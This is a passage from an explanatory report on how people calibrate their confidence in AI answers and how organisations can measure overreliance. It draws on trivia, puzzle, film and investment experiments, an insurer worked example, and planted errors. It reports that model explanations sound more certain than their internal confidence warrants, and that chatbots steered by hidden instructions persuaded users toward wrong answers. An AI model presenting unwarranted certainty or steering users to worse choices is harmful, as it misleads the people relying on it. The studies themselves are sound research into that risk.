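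In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words, its short ones 34, and its bare answers, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was, about nine. Users had more confidence in the short explanations than in the bare answers, and more still in the long ones. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers.

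Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its internal confidence justifies. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so post-training that rewards those preferences may produce explanations that are too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. Their experiments did not test either hypothesis.

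### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded, by starting them with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Users were more confident when the explanations sounded surer.

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording already matched. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%. With only these ratings, users' calibration error fell and their AUC rose for all three models, as the table shows.

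No participant used a system that worked this way. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new users. Averaged over all the cut-off points they tried for GPT-3.5, users' calibration error was 0.203 and their AUC was 0.649. Both figures are better than those for ordinary explanations, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the best cut-off points.

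Participants' confidence became more accurate with matched wording, but their decisions did not improve. In the multiple-choice tasks, they also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one, so matched wording did not raise their accuracy.

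Employees can usually look up a doubtful answer or ask a colleague, and better-matched confidence would help them decide which answers to check. Participants in the experiment could not do this, so the result does not mean that better-matched confidence is useless at work.

### How the choice of questions affects overconfidence

Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread the models' confidence roughly evenly from low to high. This let them study low-confidence answers, which would otherwise have been rare, but it also lowered the models' measured accuracy. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2's from 51% to 50%.

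A user who expects GPT-4o mini to get 80% of trivia questions right is five percentage points underconfident about the larger sample but 17 points overconfident about the selected questions. Because users' calibration errors depend on which questions are chosen, the errors in the table can't serve as estimates for ordinary use.

The finding that users are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones is probably more reliable. The models' own AUC changed much less than GPT-4o mini's accuracy did, ranging from 0.73 to 0.85 on the full sets of questions and from 0.75 to 0.78 on the selected ones. However, nobody measured the users' AUC on the full sets. All three models are now old, and newer ones are right more often and write different explanations, so the gap between model and user may have changed.

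### When the AI is almost always wrong

When an AI is usually right, it is hard to tell sensible reliance from overreliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore chose questions that their AI would get wrong. They asked about minor visual details in six films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all of these questions incorrectly. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the questions with or without the AI, and they could always decline to answer.

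In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank, while people who could consult the AI declined 3%. Across all the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore filled gaps in people's knowledge with errors and also led some people to give up correct answers they would otherwise have given.

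In one of the experiments, the 812 participants also reported their confidence after every question. Half of them received 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 30% | 76% | 38% | 74% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |

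Without the AI or payment, average confidence was within two percentage points of accuracy. With the AI, it was 66 points above accuracy. The averages can match even when people are poorly calibrated on individual questions, and a confidence rating is hard to interpret when someone has declined to answer, but neither problem could explain a gap of 66 points.

Payment reduced the harm but did not remove it. Paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and a larger share of their answers was correct. In the next experiment, people received a reminder of the payments before every question. Paid participants then declined to answer 8% of questions with the AI and 41% without it. At these rates, a person would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and about three cents without it.

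In the last experiment, the AI's answers appeared automatically, as they do in many search engines. The results were much the same, with people declining 1% of the questions without payment and 7% with payment.

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with the AI gave themselves a 74% chance on average, so they were mostly acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. Telling people to admit ignorance more often may therefore have little effect if they don't realise they don't know the answer.

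The results show that people are susceptible to wrong answers, but not how well calibrated people are on average, because the researchers' choice of questions determines whether the same confidence is too high or too low. For example, if confidence remained at 76% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be 14 points underconfident. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others, so participants may have had good reason to expect an AI to answer such questions correctly.

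Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Their design does resemble real use on a topic where a biased system is nearly always wrong. If a model has learned a false dose for one drug, a nurse who asks about that drug is in the same position as these participants, however accurate the model is about other drugs.

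### Accepting correct and faulty advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants a mix of right and wrong advice on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

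In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They then followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

These rates can also be used to measure discrimination. If accepting advice counts as high confidence and rejecting it as low, the AUC is the average of the share of right advice that people accepted (92.7%) and the share of wrong advice that they rejected (20.2%), or 0.56. This is close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers's participants achieved with their ratings, although the tasks were quite different.

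The 79.8% figure overstates ChatGPT's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy fell to 31.5% on puzzles where ChatGPT was wrong, which is a better measure of the harm, and rose to 71.0% on puzzles where it was right.

People who could use ChatGPT were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. ChatGPT was wrong about half the time, so its users got about 51% of the puzzles right. Access to ChatGPT raised accuracy by about five percentage points but confidence by 12, so overconfidence, the gap between the two, grew from about 20 points to 26. People who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

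The third experiment measured 450 people's confidence after each puzzle. When ChatGPT was available, confidence averaged 82%, with no detectable difference between puzzles where ChatGPT was right and those where it was wrong. People's accuracy was 74% when ChatGPT was right and 38% when it was wrong. If confidence was 82% in both cases, people were overconfident by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and by about 44 when it was wrong. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, as each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

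Half of the people in this experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice (92% compared with 88%). By the same calculation as before, the AUC is 0.67 for this group and 0.54 for the other. They still followed most of the wrong advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

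Time pressure made people less accurate but not clearly more likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, people without a time limit followed 80% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. Those given 30 seconds per puzzle followed 67% of the right advice and 72% of the wrong advice. Their higher rate for wrong advice than for right advice could be due to chance.

### Rejecting good advice

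Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore an AI that could help them. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 170 of the 485 participants consulted ChatGPT once or never. Without a time limit, these people got about 52% of the puzzles right. Those who consulted it more often got 80% right when ChatGPT was correct and 20% when it was wrong, or about 50% overall.

Ignoring the AI therefore did not lower people's scores in this experiment, because its advice was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the frequent users would have scored about 74%, and those who ignored it would have missed out on more than 20 points. Whether someone relies on an AI too much or too little depends on how good its advice is.

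Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take advice from algorithms. The term became common after a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This aversion may extend to AI advice on investments. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined receiving advice about the stock market. They were generally less likely to follow it if they knew AI had helped produce it. But the scenarios were imaginary, and lower reliance is a mistake only if the advice is good.

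The aversion is weaker, or even reversed, when people see actual advice. In three experiments with real payments and 1,176 participants, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when other participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. Participants did not systematically favour answers from humans.

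Rejecting an AI's advice can also leave people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received advice that disagreed with their own judgement. Advice presented as coming from AI was linked to lower confidence, and the drop was larger among people who rejected it. AI may raise confidence mainly when people have no firm answer of their own, as with the film questions. If the advice is wrong, someone who correctly rejects it may end up less sure than someone who accepts it.

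*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that neither aversion to algorithms nor a preference for them explains the evidence. People may underuse good systems and rely too much on poor ones. An organisation that tries only to reduce trust could therefore replace overreliance with underuse.

### Does distrust protect people?

Research at City St George's, University of London, found that an aversion to AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions, and that people could have a negative attitude to AI while knowingly depending on it. The news agency pressetext described the research in its November 2026 report *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*.

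Earlier experiments at the same university show how researchers measure this influence. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, had 138 people play an investment game, and then repeated the study with 578 more. In each round, participants chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose a final amount. The weight of advice is how far they moved towards the adviser's figure:

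$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final amount} - \text{initial amount}}{\text{advised amount} - \text{initial amount}}$$

In the first study, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.43. At that weight, a person who first invests £100 and is advised to invest £200 settles on £143. Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), but they gave AI and human advice about the same weight. Only people with strong preferences gave more weight to advice from the kind of adviser they preferred.

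Even a specific reason to distrust a chatbot may not reduce its influence on users. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people took part, and 64% chose the better fund without a chatbot's advice. That share rose to about 87% when a chatbot recommended the better fund and fell to about 34% when it recommended the worse one (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Telling some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not measurably reduce its influence. Humans whom the researchers paid to persuade participants were less effective than the chatbot.

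The participants showed some judgement about the advice. Assuming the chatbot never pushed anyone towards the opposite of what it recommended, the good advice corrected about 64% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund, while the bad advice misled about 47% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one. But one fund was always better, so participants could have rejected the bad advice by comparing the funds carefully. Users of a language model can rarely check an answer so easily.

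Stated trust did predict behaviour in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. People with higher trust in AI consulted ChatGPT more often, and for each standard deviation of additional trust, the odds of following its wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high. The London research measured a different attitude, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. Someone can prefer human advisers and still believe that an AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on ChatGPT may have led people to report more trust in it.

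A staff survey that finds widespread distrust of AI is weak evidence that staff will reject its wrong answers. An employee may say she distrusts chatbots, but give a particular answer a 75% chance of being right and use it without checking. To find out whether her confidence is justified, her employer would need to record how likely she thought each answer was to be right and which answers were correct.

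## How can an organisation measure whether its users' confidence is calibrated?

An organisation can measure its users' calibration on a few hundred of its own tasks. Users estimate how likely each AI answer is to be right, other people work out the correct answers, and the organisation compares the users' estimates with how often the AI was right. For example, an insurer's staff might ask an AI assistant whether a policy covers a customer's claim, then accept or reject its yes-or-no answer.

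### A procedure

The insurer could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of the claims for which staff use the assistant.
2. When the assistant answers a sampled claim, ask the user how likely the answer is to be correct, before she checks it or learns the outcome. Save her rating, her decision and the version of the model.
3. Give the same claims to experts who have seen neither the rating nor the assistant's answer, and ask them to decide each claim.
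4. Group the answers by the user's confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changes the model, or the insurer changes its instructions or documents.

In step 2, participants should estimate the probability that an answer is correct, as in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, rather than rate their trust in it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that some adjust their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted ChatGPT's information 100% if a mistake was acceptable, but only 70–80% if the information had to be correct. An answer's accuracy doesn't depend on its use, so stated trust can't simply be compared with accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI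 Collaboration* (2026) separates three things that a question about trust can mix up: how likely the answer is to be correct, how confident the AI seems, and what the participant intends to do.

The experts in step 3 must not see the assistant's answer, because it could influence them too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that studies often judge the quality of reviewed data by how often the reviewers agree. But reviewers who have all seen the same AI suggestion may agree on the same mistake. When two of the insurer's experts disagree, a third can decide. A breast screening service in Australia handles mammograms this way, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

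The experts' form should also require the same amount of work for "covered" as for "not covered", because people may avoid the answer that takes more work. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't have to.

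In its *Human review* guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. If the insurer sets these before it sees the results, it can't later decide that whatever gap it found is acceptable.

### Two hundred answers

Suppose the insurer collects 200 ratings.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Margin of error (points) |
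|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | +15 | ±8 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | +10 | ±12 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 | ±15 |
| All (average 83.5%) | 200 | 148 | 74% | +9.5 | ±6 |

On average, the staff are overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. The calibration error, which ignores the direction of each gap, is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.5 points. The AUC is 0.59, so their ratings are only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

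The last column gives 95% margins of error, from the usual formula for an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ answers:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The overall gap and the gap for answers rated 95% are both larger than their margins. The gaps in the other two groups could be due to chance. The insurer can conclude that its staff are too sure of the answers they trust most, but not that they are too cautious about the doubtful ones.

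Chance also inflates the calibration error, because a gap in either direction adds to it. Perfectly calibrated staff who gave these 200 ratings would still have a calibration error of about three points on average. The result of 11.5 points is well above that, but a result of four would not be evidence of a problem.

Two hundred answers are enough to detect an overall gap of about ten points, but measuring accuracy at a single confidence level takes far more. The insurer would need about 350 answers rated 60%, and therefore about 1,750 answers in total, to measure their accuracy to within five points. If it collects another 200 ratings after a model update, it can measure the change in the overall gap only to within about nine points.

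These margins assume that the ratings are independent. Ratings from the same person, or about the same question, tend to be similar, so they contain less information. Beck and colleagues allowed for this with a design effect of 1.25, which treats 200 ratings as equivalent to 160 independent ones. The same adjustment would widen the insurer's overall margin from 6.1 to 6.8 points. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 ratings from each participant but considered this too few to calculate individual calibration errors, so they pooled the ratings. The insurer should also treat its result as a measurement of the team.

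### Why surveys and usage figures are not enough

The insurer probably already knows how often its staff use the assistant and how satisfied they are, but neither figure measures whether the answers were correct. The staff accepted 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%, and 36 of those they accepted were wrong.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither count shows whether people were right to agree or to change their minds. Raees and Papangelis add that users may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

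Satisfaction is also a weak measure because people can't be dissatisfied with errors they haven't noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 18% of users said they had never experienced a hallucination and 14% were unsure. Some of them may have accepted false answers without knowing it. Usage figures and surveys are still an easy way to spot a sudden change, which the insurer can then investigate with a proper sample.

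### Acceptance and rejection

The insurer's staff accepted 36 of the 52 wrong answers, so overreliance was 69%. They rejected 8 of the 148 right answers, so underreliance was 5%. The margin of error for the overreliance figure is about 13 percentage points because it is based on only 52 answers.

The staff rejected 24 answers in total, although they had rated every answer at least 60% likely to be right. With a yes-or-no question, submitting the opposite of an answer you think is probably right makes little sense, but people do behave inconsistently in this way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fogliato and co-workers in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and also made a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule linked the estimates to the predictions. An organisation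 should therefore record both confidence and behaviour instead of inferring one from the other.

### Farm claims and home claims

Of the 200 claims, 140 were for homes and 60 for farms. The average confidence was 83.5% for both, but the assistant was right on 80% of the home claims and only 60% of the farm claims.

| | Claims | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Margin of error (points) |
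|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 140 | 83.5% | 80% | +3.5 | ±7 |
| Farms | 60 | 83.5% | 60% | +23.5 | ±12 |

The staff's overconfidence about farm claims is clear, while the gap for home claims could be due to chance. If the insurer told its staff to trust the assistant ten points less, they would probably become underconfident about home claims and would remain overconfident about farm claims.

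Splitting the results by only one factor at a time can miss miscalibration. Suppose new staff were ten points overconfident about farm claims and ten points underconfident about home claims, experienced staff were the reverse, and all four combinations were equally common. The average gap between confidence and accuracy would be zero for new staff, experienced staff, farm claims and home claims, even though confidence was off by ten points in every combination.

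Multicalibration, the requirement that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed for predictions about people, deals with such overlapping groups. For every group $g$ on a chosen list, and every level of confidence $v$, the accuracy must be within a small tolerance $\alpha$ of that confidence:

$$\bigl|P(\text{correct} \mid g,\ \text{confidence} = v) - v\bigr| \le \alpha$$

The list can include farm claims, new staff, and farm claims handled by new staff, so one answer may count in several groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that groups may also be based on continuous features or on a model's internal activity, but an organisation needs only named groups.

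*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* uses this practical version, with a fixed list of groups that people can interpret, such as comments that mention a particular religion. It also divides each group's error by the group's size, so a large error in a small group still stands out.

A fixed list can still omit the group with the problem, as *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes one algorithm that looks for such groups without a list of protected groups. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. It corrects a model's scores, but no algorithm can correct staff's beliefs in the same way. The insurer can only tell staff how accurate the assistant is for each kind of claim, or show a warning beside farm claims.

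Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the insurer tested 20 independent groups of perfectly calibrated ratings, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared miscalibrated at the usual 95% level. It should choose a short list of groups in advance and test the worst one again on new claims before acting. The insurer needs about 75 answers from each group to measure accuracy to within ten percentage points, and about 300 to measure it to within five. It can sample more claims from a rare group to reach these numbers, provided it gives them less weight in the overall result.

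### Did the AI change anyone's mind?

The overreliance figure of 69% includes cases where the user would have made the same mistake alone. To separate out those cases, the insurer needs to know what each user thought before seeing the assistant's answer. Suppose the staff had first decided each of the 200 claims by themselves. They and the assistant were both right about 116 claims and both wrong about 20. They disagreed about the other 64, with the staff right about 32 and the assistant right about 32. The staff alone were therefore 74% accurate, the same as the assistant.

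After seeing the assistant's answers, they changed their minds about 40 of the 64 claims. The result looks very different depending on which published measure is used.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 36 of 52 | 69% |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | 8 of 148 | 5% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 16 of 32 | 50% |
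| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Final decisions that were right | 156 of 200 | 78% |

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the first two measures, which they call the traditional view. Another ten used the next two measures, which Schemmer and co-workers introduced in 2023. These measures leave out the 20 shared mistakes because the assistant did not cause them. The remaining two studies classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

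The measures by Schemmer and co-workers are better for finding out how the assistant affects its users. The shared mistakes matter just as much to customers as the others, so the insurer should report both sets. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that some researchers look only at whether people with AI do better than people alone. The assistant passes that test, because it raised accuracy from 74% to 78%, but the result does not show how much better the staff could have done.

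Asking for a first answer takes time and can change behaviour. In some of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, making people think before they accepted advice reduced overreliance. The insurer could ask for first answers on a random part of the sample and compare the acceptance rate with that for the other claims. It also has good reason to measure its own rate instead of using a published one, since 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI.

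### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong answers?

Guo and colleagues argue that overreliance and underreliance rates can mislead, because they don't separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. For example, an overreliance rate of 69% and an underreliance rate of 5% could lead an organisation to conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its users should trust the AI less. Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

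Of the 64 disagreements, 40 were about home claims, where the assistant was right 28 times, and 24 were about farm claims, where it was right only 4 times. Someone who knew these rates would follow the assistant on home claims and keep their own answer on farm claims, getting 28 + 20 = 48 of the 64 right. Adding the 116 claims that both sides got right gives 164 correct, compared with 156 for the real staff and 148 for always following the assistant or always keeping one's own answer.

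This ideal decision-maker follows the assistant in 40 of the 64 disagreements, which is exactly how often the staff followed it. They trusted it the right amount but on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide the total loss into these two parts:

$$\frac{R-B}{R-R_0} = \underbrace{\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0}}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

$R$ is the ideal score (164), $B$ is the staff's score (156), and $R_0$ is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it (148). $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the staff do (also 164). The reliance loss is therefore zero and the discrimination loss is 8/16, or 50%. The staff gained half of what they could have gained by combining their own knowledge with the assistant's. Lowering their trust in general would not recover the rest,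 but telling them about farm claims might.

The same pattern appeared when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the drop in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that consistently outperformed them. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from the participants' own opinions, so the experiment could show little about good teamwork.

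The method's main weakness is that the ideal score depends on what the decision-maker could have known. If she could recognise each mistake, and not just the type of claim, she would get all 64 disagreements right and score 180. The staff's loss would then be 24 decisions, 8 from following the assistant too often and 16 from following it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. Poor discrimination is the insurer's larger problem under both assumptions, but whether its staff also trust the assistant too much depends on which assumption is right.

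### The cost of a mistake

Neither the calibration error nor the overreliance rate takes account of what a mistake costs. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score that does. They start from the confidence above which it is worth using an answer without checking it:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{loss from using a wrong answer}}{\text{loss from using a wrong answer} + \text{saving from using a right one}}$$

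Suppose a check costs £100 in staff time, and each wrong answer that a check would have caught costs a further £900. The threshold for using an answer unchecked is 900/(900 + 100), or 90%. Staff who follow this rule will use the 100 answers they rated at 95% without checking. They will save £8,000 on the 80 right answers and lose £18,000 on the 20 wrong ones, so they would have done better to check all 100. If a wrong answer cost only £100, they would save £8,000 and lose £2,000. The same calibration error of 11.5 points therefore leads to a bad decision only when a wrong answer costs £900.

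Subramani and colleagues designed their score for software that estimates whether a model's answer is right, but the same arithmetic applies to people. The score also helps an organisation decide where to measure first. Measurement is most urgent where users are confident enough to skip checking an answer and a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Planting known errors

Overreliance becomes harder to measure as an assistant improves. If the insurer's assistant were right 98% of the time, 200 answers would contain about four errors, and collecting 52 errors would take about 2,600 answers. One solution is to mix known wrong answers (seeded errors) with the assistant's real answers and count how many the staff catch.

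Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that would randomly add images of guns and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags and record how screeners responded. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport, where the system altered 2.9% of X-rays. Screeners who reported a threat immediately learned whether it was planted. If it was, they had to examine the bag again without the added image.

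Screeners' scores on the planted images did predict how well they found real objects. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons, dummy bombs and similar items past the X-ray. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who catches 90% of planted threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones.

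A score for one person requires many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, and that took an average of 214 images. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, predicts the reliability $r_k$ of a test $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$:

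$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With 20 images instead of 100, $k$ is 0.2 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.32, so most of the variation in scores would be noise. Office workers may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, but an insurer that plants 20 errors per employee should not rank its staff by the results. It could still measure a team's overreliance to within about six or seven percentage points by planting ten errors for each of 20 employees.

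An organisation can also plant errors to test whether people treat AI differently from a colleague. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grading error. They were less likely to correct it when they believed an AI system rather than a person had made it.

### Risks of planted errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Frequent planted errors would therefore make the insurer's staff look more vigilant than they normally are.

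Planted errors might also make staff reject more right answers. Chen and Howe tested whether adding many images with known targets would help people find simulated tumours, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. The participants were young adults in a laboratory, not radiologists, and only 13 or 14 people did the main search in each experiment. Still, an organisation that counts only the planted errors its staff catch could mistake general suspicion for skill, so it should also count the right answers they reject.

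Airports usually alter 1–4% of images. If the insurer planted errors in 3% of claims, it would need about 6,700 claims to plant 200 errors. Even at this rate, if the assistant's real error rate were 2%, the staff would encounter errors in about 5% of answers and might reasonably start to trust it less.

Planted errors must also resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of threats. The insurer could avoid this by reusing mistakes its assistant has made.

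Unlike a picture of a gun, a planted wrong answer could do harm by leading the insurer to refuse a valid claim. The insurer should plant errors only in copies of closed claims, or in a system that stops the decision before it takes effect, and it should correct the user immediately. Vicente and Matute's participants continued to repeat an AI's mistakes after the AI was gone, so an uncorrected planted error might do lasting damage. Buser and colleagues note that feedback can also mislead, because a screener who reports a threat and learns that it was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, the insurer's staff could rightly doubt an answer, learn that it was not planted, and wrongly assume that it is correct.

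Secret tests can damage staff's goodwill towards their employer. Chen and Howe told their participants about the added images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and the screeners in the airport study also knew about the system. Telling staff that planted errors exist, without saying where, seems a sensible compromise. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as an option for organisations to consider, but does not expect all of them to use it.

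### When the truth is late, costly or disputed

A bank may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It can save each user's confidence rating with the model's version and score the rating when the outcome is known, but by then the bank may no longer use that model. In the meantime, experts can judge whether the model's answer was right given the information available at the time.

The bank will also never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Outcomes known for only some cases can be very misleading. If the insurer had checked only the answers its staff rejected, it would have found 8 of 24 right and concluded that the assistant was 33% accurate instead of 74%.

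If expert checks are expensive, the insurer can limit them to answers that staff rated at 95%, which are also the ones staff are most likely to use without checking. Checking 60 of these would measure the group's accuracy to within about ten points, which is precise enough to establish the gap of 15. Checking 60 answers chosen at random from the full set would measure overall accuracy only to within 11 points, which is too imprecise to establish the overall gap of 9.5. The result for the 95% group would not apply to the other answers.

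Sometimes there is no agreed correct answer against which to check users' confidence. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply calibration to many decisions it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker in a storm who asks an AI which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is injured. Her trust in the answer was justified, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method, which assumes that the options and the value of each outcome are already known.

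The objection is strong for decisions such as whether to enter a new market, where people disagree about the goal as well as the facts. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a policy covers a claim. Many requests contain both kinds of question, and an organisation can measure confidence in the factual parts, such as the size of the market, without grading the final decision. For the rest, Benk and Sokol suggest judging the process by whether the decision-maker considered the right goals and alternatives and chose a suitable way to decide.

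Experts can also disagree about a factual question, such as what an ambiguous clause in a policy means. The insurer could ask ten experts to interpret the clause independently, then compare the user's confidence with the share who agree with the assistant. If seven agree, a confidence of 95% is hard to justify. This measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy, because all ten could make the same mistake.

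## How can an organisation find bias and data faults in a system it uses?

Measuring users' confidence can show an organisation that its staff trust a system too much on some topics, but not what is wrong with the system. How far the organisation can investigate the fault depends on how it obtained the system. A company that trains its own model can inspect all the data. One that adapts another company's model, or connects it to its own documents, can inspect only the data it added. A buyer of a finished service normally sees none of the data and has to judge the system by its answers.

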